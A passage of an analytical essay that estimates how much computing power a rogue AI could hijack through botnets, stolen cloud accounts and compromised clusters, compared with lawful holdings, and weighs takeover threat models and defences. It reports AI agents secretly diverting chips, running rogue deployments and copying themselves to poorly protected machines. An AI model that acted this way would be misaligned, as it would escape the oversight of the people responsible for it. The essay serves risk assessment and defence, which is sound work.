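No chip reaches its rated speed in practice. In the 111 test runs that Epoch AI compared with its calculations, chips achieved about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. A fair estimate of how much less work hijacked machines do should therefore compare them with what well-run data centres achieve.

### Training over the internet

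Training puts more strain on the network. In the usual method, many chips each hold a copy of the model, process different pieces of text and work out how the weights should change. They then exchange these changes, average them and update every copy before the next step.

Training a large model over home internet connections would be far too slow without changes to the training method. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers a 671-billion-parameter model trained over connections of 60 megabits per second. Each exchange of data between machines would take about eight days, and training requires about 235,000 exchanges, so it would take about 5,000 years.

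A method called DiLoCo reduces the traffic by making exchanges rare. Each computer, or group of computers, trains its own copy of the model for perhaps 30 to 500 steps before averaging its accumulated changes with the others'. With 500 steps between exchanges, the network carries one five-hundredth as much data, and in the original experiments the model was only slightly worse.

Compression reduces the traffic further. For Covenant-72B, a model trained over the internet in 2026, participants sent only the largest changes and rounded them to 2 bits each, which made each exchange at least 146 times smaller. They also exchanged changes only once every 30 steps. Together these cut the traffic by a factor of about 4,400, which would reduce the 5,000 years in the example to a little over one year.

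That would still require every participant to hold a full copy of the model, which home computers cannot do. A different system, Agora, divides the model's layers among computers and compresses the data they exchange about a hundredfold. It also averages a small part of the weights in the background, so the computers do not have to wait.

The table shows some of the largest models trained this way. The number of operations is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens of training text.

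| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Participants' hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | Up to 14 servers with 8 H100s each |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | – |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Up to 20 groups of at least 8 B200s |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 330 machines, mostly with consumer cards |

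*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in its training run computed for 20 minutes and then communicated for 70 seconds, so their chips were working 94.5% of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1 was 82.1%. The resulting model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre and released in 2023. But the participants had powerful servers, each group with about 20 H100e of compute, so the training run resembles a set of hijacked clusters more than a botnet.

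The training of Pluralis-8B is closer to what a botnet could do. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 40-day run processed 63% as much text per unit of computing power as a data centre with H100s would have. Contributors' machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run, so unreliable computers are less of an obstacle than they once were.

The volunteers' machines had to meet requirements that many infected computers would not. Avraham and colleagues settled on a minimum speed of 200 megabits per second, more than three times the typical home upload speed, and a maximum delay of 80 milliseconds. In tests with slower connections, the exchanges failed more often. The researchers also checked that each machine was running the right software and had enough memory, and the participants had chosen to join.

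Slow connections might matter less for a larger model. Avraham and colleagues calculate that doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data sent between computers but quadruples the computation, so the computers spend a smaller share of their time communicating. But if each computer has little memory, a larger model has to be split across more of them, which offsets part of the gain.

When copies of a model train separately, their weights diverge, and averaging them loses some of what they learned. The model therefore learns less from each operation, which neither the 94.5% nor the 63% takes into account. According to Epoch AI, experiments with DiLoCo show that going from one group of chips to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending the trend to 10,000 groups gives a factor of about six, though nobody has trained a model with that many.

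Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated larger losses for groups of up to 16 H100-class chips connected at 100 megabits per second. Multiplied together, the two simulated losses leave two groups with 78% of the efficiency of a single cluster, 34 groups with 23%, and about 4,700 groups with 8%. Much of the loss at the largest scales occurs because the groups lack the memory to hold a model as large as their total compute would justify, so they train a smaller one for longer than is efficient. Rahman deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about scales that nobody has tested.

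Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, suits scattered machines better. Most of the work is inference, and each machine can generate attempts at a task independently. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to improve a 32-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-2. The machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. If a rogue AI already had a model's weights and each hijacked machine could run that model, the AI might therefore find it easier to improve the model than to train a new one.

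### How much training a successor would take

A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is a useful reference point, because several laws and proposals have used it to identify the most advanced models. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit operations per second, and large training runs might achieve 30% of that. With 15,000 H100s, about the raw power of the illustrative botnet of 10 million home computers, the time is:

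10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (15,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.3) ≈ 22 million seconds, or 257 days

Using 8-bit arithmetic throughout could halve the 257 days to about 130. Both figures assume that the chips are in one data centre. If 10,000 scattered groups need six times as many operations for the same result, the 257 days becomes more than four years, longer than Kimwolf's five months.

A leading model may need fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, though. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed in December that this was true of most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. Some of these were among the world's most capable models when released. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some used considerably less (凤凰网, 2026, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*). These totals include reinforcement learning and other later stages of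 training (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). A commenter on that post noted that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10<sup>26</sup>.

The disclosure makes internet training look closer to the frontier than it did a year earlier. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI thought the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest models overall. Covenant-72B used about a two-hundredth of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The record for internet training had been growing about twentyfold a year, and at that rate it would pass 10<sup>26</sup> in less than two years. Epoch AI doubted such projects could keep finding enough chips. It calculated that Folding@home's volunteers, at their peak, could have supplied only about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 100 days, before any losses.

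Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to match a given model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continued, matching a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train in December 2026 would take about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations a year later, or 43 days on the same 15,000 H100s. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80% of recent AI progress to algorithms and the rest to more compute and data.

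A rogue AI would benefit only from the algorithms it knew. Laboratories keep their best methods secret. An AI that escaped from a laboratory might know them, but one built on an open-weight model might have to rediscover them. A rogue AI would also need compute for experiments, which the figure for the final training run presumably does not include. If lawful laboratories used the same improvements on far more hardware, a successor that the rogue AI trained to match last year's best model would still be behind.

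### Discount factors

A discount factor is the useful work a hijacked machine does per H100e, as a percentage of what a well-run data centre does. Multiplying it by the H100e estimate for each kind of hijacking gives the useful compute. The H100e estimates already allow for the time that home computers are switched off and for how soon owners discover a theft, so the factors below exclude both. A "large model" has about a trillion parameters, and a "small model" fits on a 24 GB card. The values are judgements based on the calculations above, with plausible ranges in brackets.

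| Hijacked machines | Running a large model | Running a small model | Training a large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routers, cameras and television boxes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Home computers with graphics cards | 1% (0.1–3%) | 15% (5–50%) | 3% (1–10%) |
| Chips rented through stolen cloud accounts | 80% (50–100%) | 90% (70–100%) | 10% (5–40%) |
| Stolen model access keys | 100%, provider's models only | 100%, provider's models only | 0% |
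| A compromised cluster | 90% (70–100%) | 90% (70–100%) | 80% (50–100%) |

A botnet of home computers running a small model loses the most compute to cards with too little memory. If one in ten cards has 24 GB and those cards are RTX 4090s, they supply about a third of the botnet's total H100e. They also have less room for simultaneous conversations than data-centre chips, which might halve their output, leaving the equivalent of roughly 15% of the total. Smaller models would run on more of the cards but do less.

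The 3% figure for training on home computers is the product of three factors. Pluralis-8B achieved 63% of data-centre speed, learning may be one-sixth as efficient with 10,000 groups, and perhaps 30% of the available computing power has a fast enough connection. At 3%, the illustrative botnet would need about 23 years to match a 10<sup>26</sup> training run in one data centre.

The figure for chips rented through stolen accounts is 80% rather than 100% because some accounts may supply too few connected chips to hold a large model. Training is harder because 10,000 H100e might be split into hundreds of small groups rented through different accounts, and providers would cancel some of those accounts every day. A single large account with hundreds of connected chips would do much better, which is why the training range goes up to 40%.

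The 100% figure for stolen keys covers only tasks that the provider's model can do and does not refuse. A rogue AI could use the text it obtained from the model as training data, but it would have to do the training on other machines.

An AI that hijacked a whole cluster would be limited more by time than by efficiency. A cluster of 1,000 H100e held for ten days could perform about 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> training operations, roughly half of what Covenant-72B used and far short of 10<sup>26</sup>. The ten large sites in the earlier high estimate, with 1.6 million H100e in total, could perform about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two days. Joining the sites over the internet would reduce that by perhaps a third. The AI would also need its software and training data ready from the first hour, since even laboratories with full control of their machines have to interrupt large training runs to deal with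 faults. Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B, on 16,384 H100s, stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days.

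## How the two totals compare, and what could reverse the result

At the end of 2025, lawful owners were running roughly 1,070 times as much AI compute as a botnet of ten million home computers could supply. The middle estimates for all kinds of hijacking combined, which assume a botnet of only one million computers, give a ratio of about 740 to 1. Lawful owners could still lose this lead if they used only a tiny fraction of their compute for defence, or if misaligned AI took over several leading laboratories' compute from inside.

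### The estimates side by side

The comparison starts from the end of 2025, the latest date with estimates for the world, a hyperscaler and a laboratory. The middle value for the world is Epoch AI's estimate of 16 million H100e in operation, based on chips taking three months to install. The low value is based on six months, and the high value on every chip sold already running. Google owned about a quarter of the world total in each case. OpenAI's range is Epoch AI's 90% interval.

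The discounted figures show how much compute a rogue AI could use to run its own large model. That is 1% of the raw total for home computers and 90% for clusters. Most documented thefts of accounts and keys involved model access, so the table assumes that a quarter of this compute is rented chips and counts 80% of that quarter. The other three quarters is model access, which could supply a rogue AI with assistants but not with copies of itself.

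| Compute | Before discount: low / middle / high (H100e) | After discount: low / middle / high (H100e) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, in operation | 12 million / 16 million / 20 million | Unchanged | Measured |
| Google | 3 million / 4 million / 5 million | Unchanged | Measured |
| OpenAI | 1.25 million / 1.74 million / 2.19 million | Unchanged | Measured |
| Routers, cameras and television boxes | Up to 500 | 0 | Assumed |
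| Home computers with graphics chips | 300 / 1,500 / 15,000 | 3 / 15 / 150 | Assumed |
| Stolen cloud accounts and model keys | 300 / 10,000 / 100,000 | 60 / 2,000 / 20,000 | Assumed |
| Compromised clusters | 700 / 10,000 / 1.6 million | 630 / 9,000 / 1.44 million | Assumed |
| All hijacked compute | 1,300 / 21,500 / 1.72 million | 700 / 11,000 / 1.46 million | Assumed |

Epoch AI inferred the lawful figures from company records rather than measuring them directly, but they describe hardware that exists. The hijacking figures rely partly on real data, such as the size of past botnets and the bills run up with stolen keys, but nobody has seen a rogue AI control any of these amounts of compute.

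After the discount, clusters account for about four fifths of the middle total, and home computers contribute almost nothing. The choice of task does not change the total much, because clusters are good at all three tasks. The total would be about 11,500 H100e for running a small model and 8,300 for training a large one.

The high total adds together things that would probably not happen at once. It also doesn't account for how long the rogue AI would have the compute. It would have the 1.6 million H100e from clusters for only two days. The world's 16 million H100e provide about 140 billion H100e-hours in a year, or 1,800 times what the rogue AI would get from those clusters.

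### The ratio and the defensive share

The calculation is:

Ratio = lawful compute the rogue has not taken × defensive share ÷ rogue compute

For the botnet of ten million home computers, before any discount and with all lawful compute on the other side, this gives:

16,000,000 ÷ 15,000 ≈ 1,070

If lawful owners used 1% of their compute against the rogue AI, they would have 160,000 H100e, about 11 times the rogue AI's total. The two sides would be equal if the owners used about 0.09%. The 1% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real share.

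Although 0.09% is a small share of the world's compute, that amount is a larger share of any one company's. Matching the botnet alone would take about 0.4% of the compute Google had running, or about 0.9% of what OpenAI had running.

These break-even values assume that a unit of compute is equally useful to both sides. If defenders needed ten times as much compute as the attacker, for instance because they had to protect many targets while the attacker had to breach only one, the break-even share would rise from 0.09% to 0.9%. The discount for home computers favours the defenders. If a botnet can do only 1% of the large-model work of a data centre with the same nominal compute, it supplies the equivalent of 150 H100e. Lawful owners who devoted just 1% of their compute to defence would then have about 1,070 times as much as the botnet for that kind of work.

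Uncertainty about lawful holdings has little effect on the result. With 12 million H100e in operation instead of 16 million, the botnet ratio would be 800 to 1. The size and quality of the botnet matter more. If all the inputs to the botnet estimate took their high values, ten million infected computers would supply 240,000 H100e, and the ratio would fall to 67 to 1. With a billion infected computers of ordinary quality, it would fall to 11 to 1. To equal all lawful compute, the botnet would need about 10.7 billion computers, which is more than the number of people alive.

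By late 2026 the lawful total had roughly doubled to 31 million H100e. For the same botnet, this raises the ratio to about 2,070 to 1 and halves the break-even share to 0.05%.

### Losing a large site

Data-centre compute changes the ratio twice, because the rogue AI gains what the lawful side loses. Suppose it had the botnet and also took a site the size of Colossus 1, with 300,000 H100e:

(16,000,000 − 300,000) ÷ (15,000 + 300,000) ≈ 50

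One successful break-in on that scale would give a rogue AI twenty times as much compute as the entire botnet. It would raise the break-even share from 0.09% to 2%, so a defensive share of 1% would no longer be enough.

The table shows the same calculation for the other cases. A ratio below 1 means the rogue AI has more compute than the defenders are using.

| What the rogue AI holds | Rogue compute (H100e) | Lawful compute left (H100e) | Ratio with all lawful compute | Ratio with a 1% defensive share | Break-even share |
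|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet of 10 million home computers | 15,000 | 16.0 million | 1,070 to 1 | 11 to 1 | 0.09% |
| Every kind of hijacking, middle estimates | 21,500 | 16.0 million | 740 to 1 | 7 to 1 | 0.13% |
| The botnet and a site like Colossus 1 | 315,000 | 15.7 million | 50 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 2% |
| Every kind of hijacking, high estimates | 1.72 million | 14.3 million | 8 to 1 | 0.08 to 1 | 12% |
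| The botnet and all of OpenAI's compute | 1.76 million | 14.3 million | 8 to 1 | 0.08 to 1 | 12% |
| The botnet and five leading laboratories' compute | 6.1 million | 9.9 million | 1.6 to 1 | 0.02 to 1 | 62% |

A rogue AI would need to control about 27 sites like Colossus 1 at the same time to match everyone else's combined compute. That seems out of reach for an intruder because owners can quickly cut a site's power once they know about the break-in. A much smaller hijacking could still give the rogue AI more compute than the defenders are actually using, at least until they redirected more compute to defense or shut the site down.

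### A misaligned AI on compute it is allowed to use

In the OpenAI row, the company itself decides which models run on the chips it rents. If one of those models had goals of its own and OpenAI did not know, the company would be giving it compute willingly, without any break-in. Control of lawful compute would have passed from OpenAI to the model, but the chips would not count as hijacked because nobody would have used them without permission.

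Whether chips count as hijacked depends on what the company has approved. Agents hijack chips when they secretly divert them from assigned work, as OpenAI's agents did on a small scale in July 2026. A model that does its assigned work but steers the results towards its own ends is not hijacking the chips it runs on. Both could happen at the same time.

With all of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, the misaligned model would face a ratio of about 8 to 1:

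(16,000,000 − 1,743,000) ÷ (1,743,000 + 15,000) ≈ 8

This is close to an upper limit for one laboratory, because customers would notice if the model stopped serving them, and the cloud companies could disconnect the chips. But the figure leaves out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI estimates that including them would add around 25% to OpenAI's total, and at most 50%. With the extra 25%, the ratio would be about 6 to 1.

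METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that AI agents used inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. A minimal deployment would be far smaller than OpenAI's whole fleet, so the finding is stronger evidence that something like the OpenAI case could happen than that it would involve so much compute.

If the same thing happened at all five leading laboratories, the ratio would be only 1.6 to 1. If just 12 million H100e were in operation, the misaligned models would have slightly more compute than everyone else. This is the only case in the table that could reverse the result even if every other owner devoted all of its compute to defence. All five companies would have to fail at once, and their models would have to cooperate. Laboratories that train models in similar ways might well make similar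 mistakes, but models with goals of their own would not necessarily share them.

As AI compute grows, any given botnet matters less, but a hijacking of one of the largest laboratories matters more, because their compute has been growing faster than the world total. In May 2026, Epoch AI thought that forecasts of OpenAI's power capacity pointed to roughly another fourfold increase in its computing power during the year. That would give OpenAI about 7 million H100e by the end of 2026, out of a world total of 31 to 39 million. If a misaligned model controlled all of OpenAI's compute, the rest of the world would have between 3 and 5 times as much.

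In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together use 40% of the world's compute after two and a half years. If both companies lost control of their models at that point, everyone else would have 1.5 times as much compute as the models. If the companies' share were 80%, the models would have four times as much as everyone else.

### Chip smuggling as a yardstick

Smugglers have secretly accumulated compute by bringing restricted AI chips into China, though nobody has observed a rogue AI doing the same. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 660,000 H100e had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is around 3% of all compute sold worldwide and slightly more than SpaceXAI was using at the time.

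Epoch AI estimated the diverted compute in two ways. The first used indictments and news investigations describing chips that left legitimate supply chains, and gave about 530,000 H100e after adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases. The second drew on journalists' interviews with sellers inside China, and multiplied the likely number of sellers by what each might sell to get about 700,000 H100e. It is encouraging that the two estimates are close, but both ranges are wide and the methods share some of the same reports. ChinaTalk's earlier estimate of 452,000 was lower but well within Epoch AI's interval.

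The publicly alleged cases add up to almost 300,000 H100e, and two of them account for nearly 90% of that. In the larger case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware, or about 141,000 H100e. In the other, Bloomberg's reporting suggests that the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, held about 50,000 fewer Nvidia chips than it had imported, a gap of roughly 111,000 H100e. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

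Smugglers had advantages that a rogue AI would lack. Their customers had a great deal of money. At the Supermicro price of about $18,000 per H100e, 660,000 H100e would cost nearly $12 billion, and sellers in China may charge one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. By comparison, the known thefts of model access in 2026 came to about $3.4 million. China also does not prohibit the sale of these chips, so buyers could run them openly in ordinary data centres.

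Smuggled chips are also harder to take back than hijacked compute. Epoch AI notes that catching a repeat offender often exposes earlier shipments, which makes past smuggling easier to detect than to stop. By then the chips are already in China, where American authorities cannot switch them off. A cloud company can end a theft within minutes of discovering a stolen account. So smuggled compute builds up over the years, while a rogue AI would have to keep replacing much of what it hijacked.

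Even so, the smugglers took about two years to collect what buyers worldwide were acquiring about every 15 days in late 2025. If a rogue AI somehow held all 660,000 H100e as well as the botnet, legitimate actors would still have about 23 times as much compute. That makes the middle estimate of 21,500 H100e for hijacking look reasonable and the high estimate of 1.7 million look extreme, unless the AI held the compute only very briefly.

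Chip smuggling also gives a rough idea of how much stolen model access goes undetected. Epoch AI's median guess is that investigators and journalists have detected a quarter of smuggling. If the same were true of stolen model access, the real total for 2026 would be four times the known total, equivalent to about 520 H100s running for a year. The detected share could be much lower for stolen access, but the real total would have to be about 20 times that to reach the middle estimate of 10,000 H100s for rented chips and model access combined.

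### What forecasters expected

In a 2024 forum discussion, Hjalmar Wijk, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, argued that it might be hard to shut down every copy of a rogue AI with roughly human abilities. He was thinking mainly of an AI with money to buy or rent chips from the many sellers who asked few questions. Dozens or hundreds of separate groups of agents might then survive even a determined effort to find them.

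Wijk declined to argue that rogue AIs could obtain 5% or more of all graphics chips, or enough to compete with a well-resourced lawful actor. He thought the world could keep most of the supply away from them, and that their position would worsen as manufacturers and sellers handled newer chips more carefully. But he allowed that regulation, deliberate slowdowns or alignment problems might hold lawful actors back.

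Five per cent of the compute in operation at the end of 2025 would have been 800,000 H100e, more than the median estimate for smuggling into China. The middle estimate for hijacked compute is 0.13%. This later evidence fits well with Wijk's caution about how much compute a rogue AI could obtain. His claim about survival remains untested, but it does not depend on the amount of compute. A rogue AI with 0.13% of the world's compute could not outproduce the leading laboratories, but it could still be difficult to eliminate.

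Alvin Ånestrand, who writes about AI forecasting, imagined much faster growth in *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025), an alternative version of *AI 2027*, a widely read story about rapid AI progress. In his version, someone releases the weights of a sufficiently capable model in mid-2026, and copies begin to spread without human oversight. There are about 100,000 instances by November 2026, a million in early 2027 and 1.7 million by mid-2027.

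These numbers rest on the assumption that about 70% of the instances work to earn money, mostly to pay for more compute, and that another 20% carry out cyberwarfare with a government's resources. Many of the instances that earn money start with funds from the people who released them. Another assumption is that governments concentrate on the most harmful instances, because removing them all would mean shutting down most data centres, which would cost too much. The jump to a million comes after a much better model is stolen and leaked.

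Ånestrand also uses "rogue" more broadly than this comparison does. Many of the instances still follow someone's instructions, and they rent most of their compute with money they have earned. Only part of the population would be rogue AIs running on hijacked machines.

The scenario counts instances, which can be roughly converted to chips. A server with eight H100s can hold a trillion-parameter model and about 30 long conversations. An instance therefore needs about 0.27 H100e if it is one of those conversations, or 8 H100e if it has a server to itself.

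| Date in the scenario | Instances | Sharing servers (H100e) | One server each (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 100,000 | 27,000 | 800,000 |
| Early 2027 | 1 million | 270,000 | 8 million |
| Mid-2027 | 1.7 million | 450,000 | 14 million |

An AI that had to pay for its compute would presumably share servers, so the lower figures are more realistic. The lower figure for November 2026, 27,000 H100e, is close to the middle estimate for hijacking and under 0.1% of the world's compute. It would rise to 450,000 by mid-2027. If the world's compute in operation grew 2.6-fold a year from 31 million H100e in late 2026, it would reach about 50 million by mid-2027, and the rogue population would have around 0.9% of it.

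Larger models would need more chips per copy. Wijk sketched a model with ten trillion parameters running on 20 servers of eight H100s each, so a single copy would occupy 160 chips, though it could serve many instances at once. Ånestrand later wrote that he had expected rogue AIs to have larger effects, but that the leaked model was too big for more than a few million of them to run. In the scenario, the early rogue AIs also lack the compute to improve themselves much, and they remain well behind the leading laboratories.

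November 2026 has passed without any public sign of 100,000 rogue instances. As of June 2026, the Rogue AI Agent Tracker, an anonymous website, had recorded no AI that survived for long on its own or acquired new infrastructure independently. That record is weak evidence against the scenario, because its first wave was just starting in June. Incidents from the following months are a better test.

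The largest of these was the Hugging Face incident in July, which involved about 1,200 agents, or a little over 1% of the forecast population. Wijk reports that one agent set up the message board on 8 July and that more than 50 others had joined within a few hours. The group grew this quickly because OpenAI had already started all the agents, so none had to find chips to run on.

Ånestrand's scenario was more accurate about ability than about numbers. By May 2026, open-weight models could copy themselves to poorly protected machines, at least when researchers told them to and supplied suitable targets. That is near the date the scenario gives for the first AI able to replicate without human control. The copies have not yet formed a population that sustains itself by paying for or stealing enough compute to replace what it loses.

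## Whether lawful holdings answer the pre-emption objection

The size of lawful holdings suggests a reply to the objection that law, ethics and distrust hold aligned AI back. It has two premises:

1. The side with aligned AI already holds far more compute than a rogue AI could hijack.
2. The side with more compute gains more influence over what happens.

If both premises are true, aligned AI has no need to seize vulnerable machines, because a rogue AI could take them all and still be far behind. The middle estimates, at about 740 to 1, support the first premise as long as the AI running on lawful compute is aligned. The second premise is about strategy, so counting chips cannot establish it.

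### Why more compute might bring more influence

The usual support for the second premise is Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, people with similar resources have an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later how to use it, which people need to do because they do not yet know what they want in the long run.

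Suppose a misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. The people could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and every group could copy the AI's strategy. The 100 competitors would then differ only in their goals, so each should expect 1% of the eventual influence, and the people together would expect 99%. With the middle estimates for compute, there would be about 740 groups, and the rogue AI could expect a little over 0.1%.

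Christiano takes the argument from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, which proves a version of it. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action and the players then divide a fixed prize. The game is symmetric if each player's share depends only on the actions, not on who the players are. Taylor proves that in a symmetric game, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for any whole number k above 1, can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the prize if it knows how its opponents choose their actions.

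The proof works like the example of the 99 groups. The coalition forms k − 1 groups the size of the opposition, and each group picks its actions with the same probabilities as the opposition does. The opposition is then interchangeable with each of these groups, so it can expect at most 1/k of the prize. This is true even if nobody knows beforehand which resources will be valuable.

At 740 to 1, the theorem guarantees 99.87% of the prize. If lawful owners used only 1% of their compute for defence, the ratio would fall to about 7 to 1 and the guarantee to 87.5%. For small majorities, the guarantee can fall well below the coalition's share of the players. A commenter on Taylor's post noted that a coalition of nearly two-thirds may be unable to get more than half.

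A game with five players shows how this can happen. Each player chooses red or blue. Everyone who picked the more popular colour pays a dollar, and those who picked the other colour share the money. Two players who agree to choose different colours always profit from the other three. The three lose $3 between them if they all choose the same colour, and 50 cents if they split two and one.

Taylor's theorem also requires the coalition to be able to copy its opponents, and according to the pre-emption objection, aligned AI can't. How much the coalition loses by being unable to copy an action depends on what the action gains. Seizing vulnerable machines gains compute, and the comparison already counts all the compute the rogue AI could plausibly hijack as part of its holdings. The lawful side therefore loses very little, in relative terms, by not seizing machines itself. But if the forbidden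 action is something like releasing defensive nanobots, the loss can't be measured in compute.

Copying a rogue AI's strategy for gaining resources is hard even when doing so is legal. Taylor points out that the best strategy depends on an agent's circumstances, such as its location, so another agent cannot simply repeat the same steps. Defenders also have to know what the rogue AI is doing, which it would presumably try to hide.

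### How the assumption can fail

Christiano lists eleven ways in which the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. Six of them bear on compute.

| Possible failure | Consequence for compute |
|---|---|
| People can build capable AI but not align it | Lawful compute may run AI that works against its owners |
| People care about more than long-run influence | Owners use most of their compute for other things |
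| AIs with simple, explicit goals cooperate more easily | A small, united side faces a large, divided one |
| People are more fragile than software | Threatening people may take less compute than protecting them |
| A minority can threaten to destroy everything unless it gets an equal share | A small holding may bring a disproportionate amount of influence |
| Some agents do not mind risking the world's destruction | A rogue AI can use dangerous methods that careful owners would not copy |

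Christiano considers the first the most important. He concludes that the assumption is close enough to true to be a useful starting point. Some critics conclude from the same list that the assumption is mostly false. For compute, the disagreement is about how much each failure reduces an advantage of 740 to 1.

### Rivals, customers and hidden opponents

Taylor's groups don't have to work together. Each only has to be as well organised as the opposition, so competition among lawful owners and hostility between some of their governments matter less than they might seem. At the end of 2025, SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading laboratories by compute, had about 29 times the middle estimate for all hijacked compute. Even if perfect unity made each of the rogue AI's chips ten times as effective, lawful owners together would still have a 74 to 1 advantage.

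The harder problem is who pays. At $3 per H100e-hour, matching the rogue AI's 21,500 H100e would cost about $1.5 million a day, or $565 million a year. That is about 3.5% of what OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025. Any large company could afford it, but each has a reason to wait because it would benefit if another company paid.

Customers and research already use most of the compute. Christiano gives the example of an AI that has 1% of the world's resources and devotes all of it to gaining influence, while people devote only a tenth of theirs. The AI might then gain about 10% of the influence. At a ratio of 740 to 1 between lawful and rogue compute, the rogue AI would gain about 1.3% of the influence if lawful owners used a tenth of their compute to oppose it, but 12% if they used a hundredth.

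Owners can devote a larger share of their compute to defence in an emergency, for example by pausing research, but only if they know there is one. RAND, an American research organisation, ran an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential*, RAND's report on the exercise, says that identifying the attacker was a key need because it would shape the international response. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare fast, flexible ways to contain an AI, and that developers and governments coordinate across borders.

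A rogue AI that nobody noticed might also grow. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a scenario in which someone tells an AI to hide, build self-replicating factories, and improve itself until it finds a way to take over. A rogue AI could try the same thing without being told to. If it started at the middle estimate and doubled its compute every month, it would need about 11 months to catch up with lawful owners, whose total grows 2.6-fold a year. After five months it would have about 690,000 H100e, slightly more than smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Staying hidden at that size would be difficult, especially for an AI that had to steal its machines.

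### When a small amount of compute is enough

The ratio of lawful to rogue compute matters most when the two sides compete at the same task, such as research, earning money or looking for flaws in software. It matters much less if the rogue AI needs only a fixed amount of compute to succeed. If a goal requires 1,000 H100e, a rogue AI with 2,000 has enough whether lawful owners hold 2 million or 200 million.

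A rogue AI would need very little compute to survive. One server with eight H100s can run a trillion-parameter model and makes up about 0.00005% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. No realistic compute advantage held by legitimate actors would rule out survival on that scale. A copy on one server might achieve little, but it could wait for a better opportunity.

Training a successor takes much more compute. After the discount for training, the middle estimate for hijacked compute is 8,300 H100e, which would take about 465 days to complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The rogue AI would have to keep replacing machines during the run. But if algorithms improved sixfold in a year and the rogue AI knew the improvements, it could get the same result in about 77 days. The compute needed for a given result can therefore fall quickly while the ratio of legitimate to hijacked compute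 stays the same.

The amount of compute needed to cause serious harm is the most important threshold and the least certain. Attackers may be able to damage a power grid or another vital system with far less compute than its defenders need to protect it. More compute in lawful hands would help here only if the defenders used it to make the target harder to attack.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues for that kind of protection. If defences could stop even a superintelligent AI from doing harm, they would also stop one that obeyed a criminal, a hostile state or a company trying to take over. The defenders would not have to find the rogue AI first or know how much compute it had. This would be demanding, though, because the defences would have to cover every important target.

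### One weak point among many

A rogue AI could still attack the weakest point. But far more defenders than attackers look for software flaws, according to *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause AI development. This imbalance favours the reply based on lawful holdings.

A simple model shows how far greater numbers could help. Suppose both sides search the same software, and each unit of compute is equally likely to find a given flaw first. If defenders have R times as much compute, the chance that the rogue AI finds it first is:

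1 ÷ (R + 1)

If lawful actors had 7 times the rogue AI's compute, the rogue AI would find 12 or 13 of every 100 flaws first. If they had 740 times as much, it would have about a 13% chance of being first to at least one of the 100. Lawful compute therefore greatly reduces the risk that the rogue AI finds a flaw first, but even an enormous advantage does not eliminate it.

Finding a flaw is also only the first step in fixing it. As PauseAI points out, installing patches takes longer than attacking. A defender with a thousand times the attacker's compute could write a patch faster but could not make an owner install it.

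*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* proposes a "single domain theorem", under which attackers who can win in any one domain sufficient for takeover defeat the defence as a whole. This is true almost by definition, because "sufficient" means that nothing else could stop the takeover. The theorem's importance depends on whether such a domain exists. If takeover requires several steps, such as obtaining machines, money and human help, defenders get several chances to interrupt it, and the weakest point in the defence matters less.

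### When lawful compute runs misaligned AI

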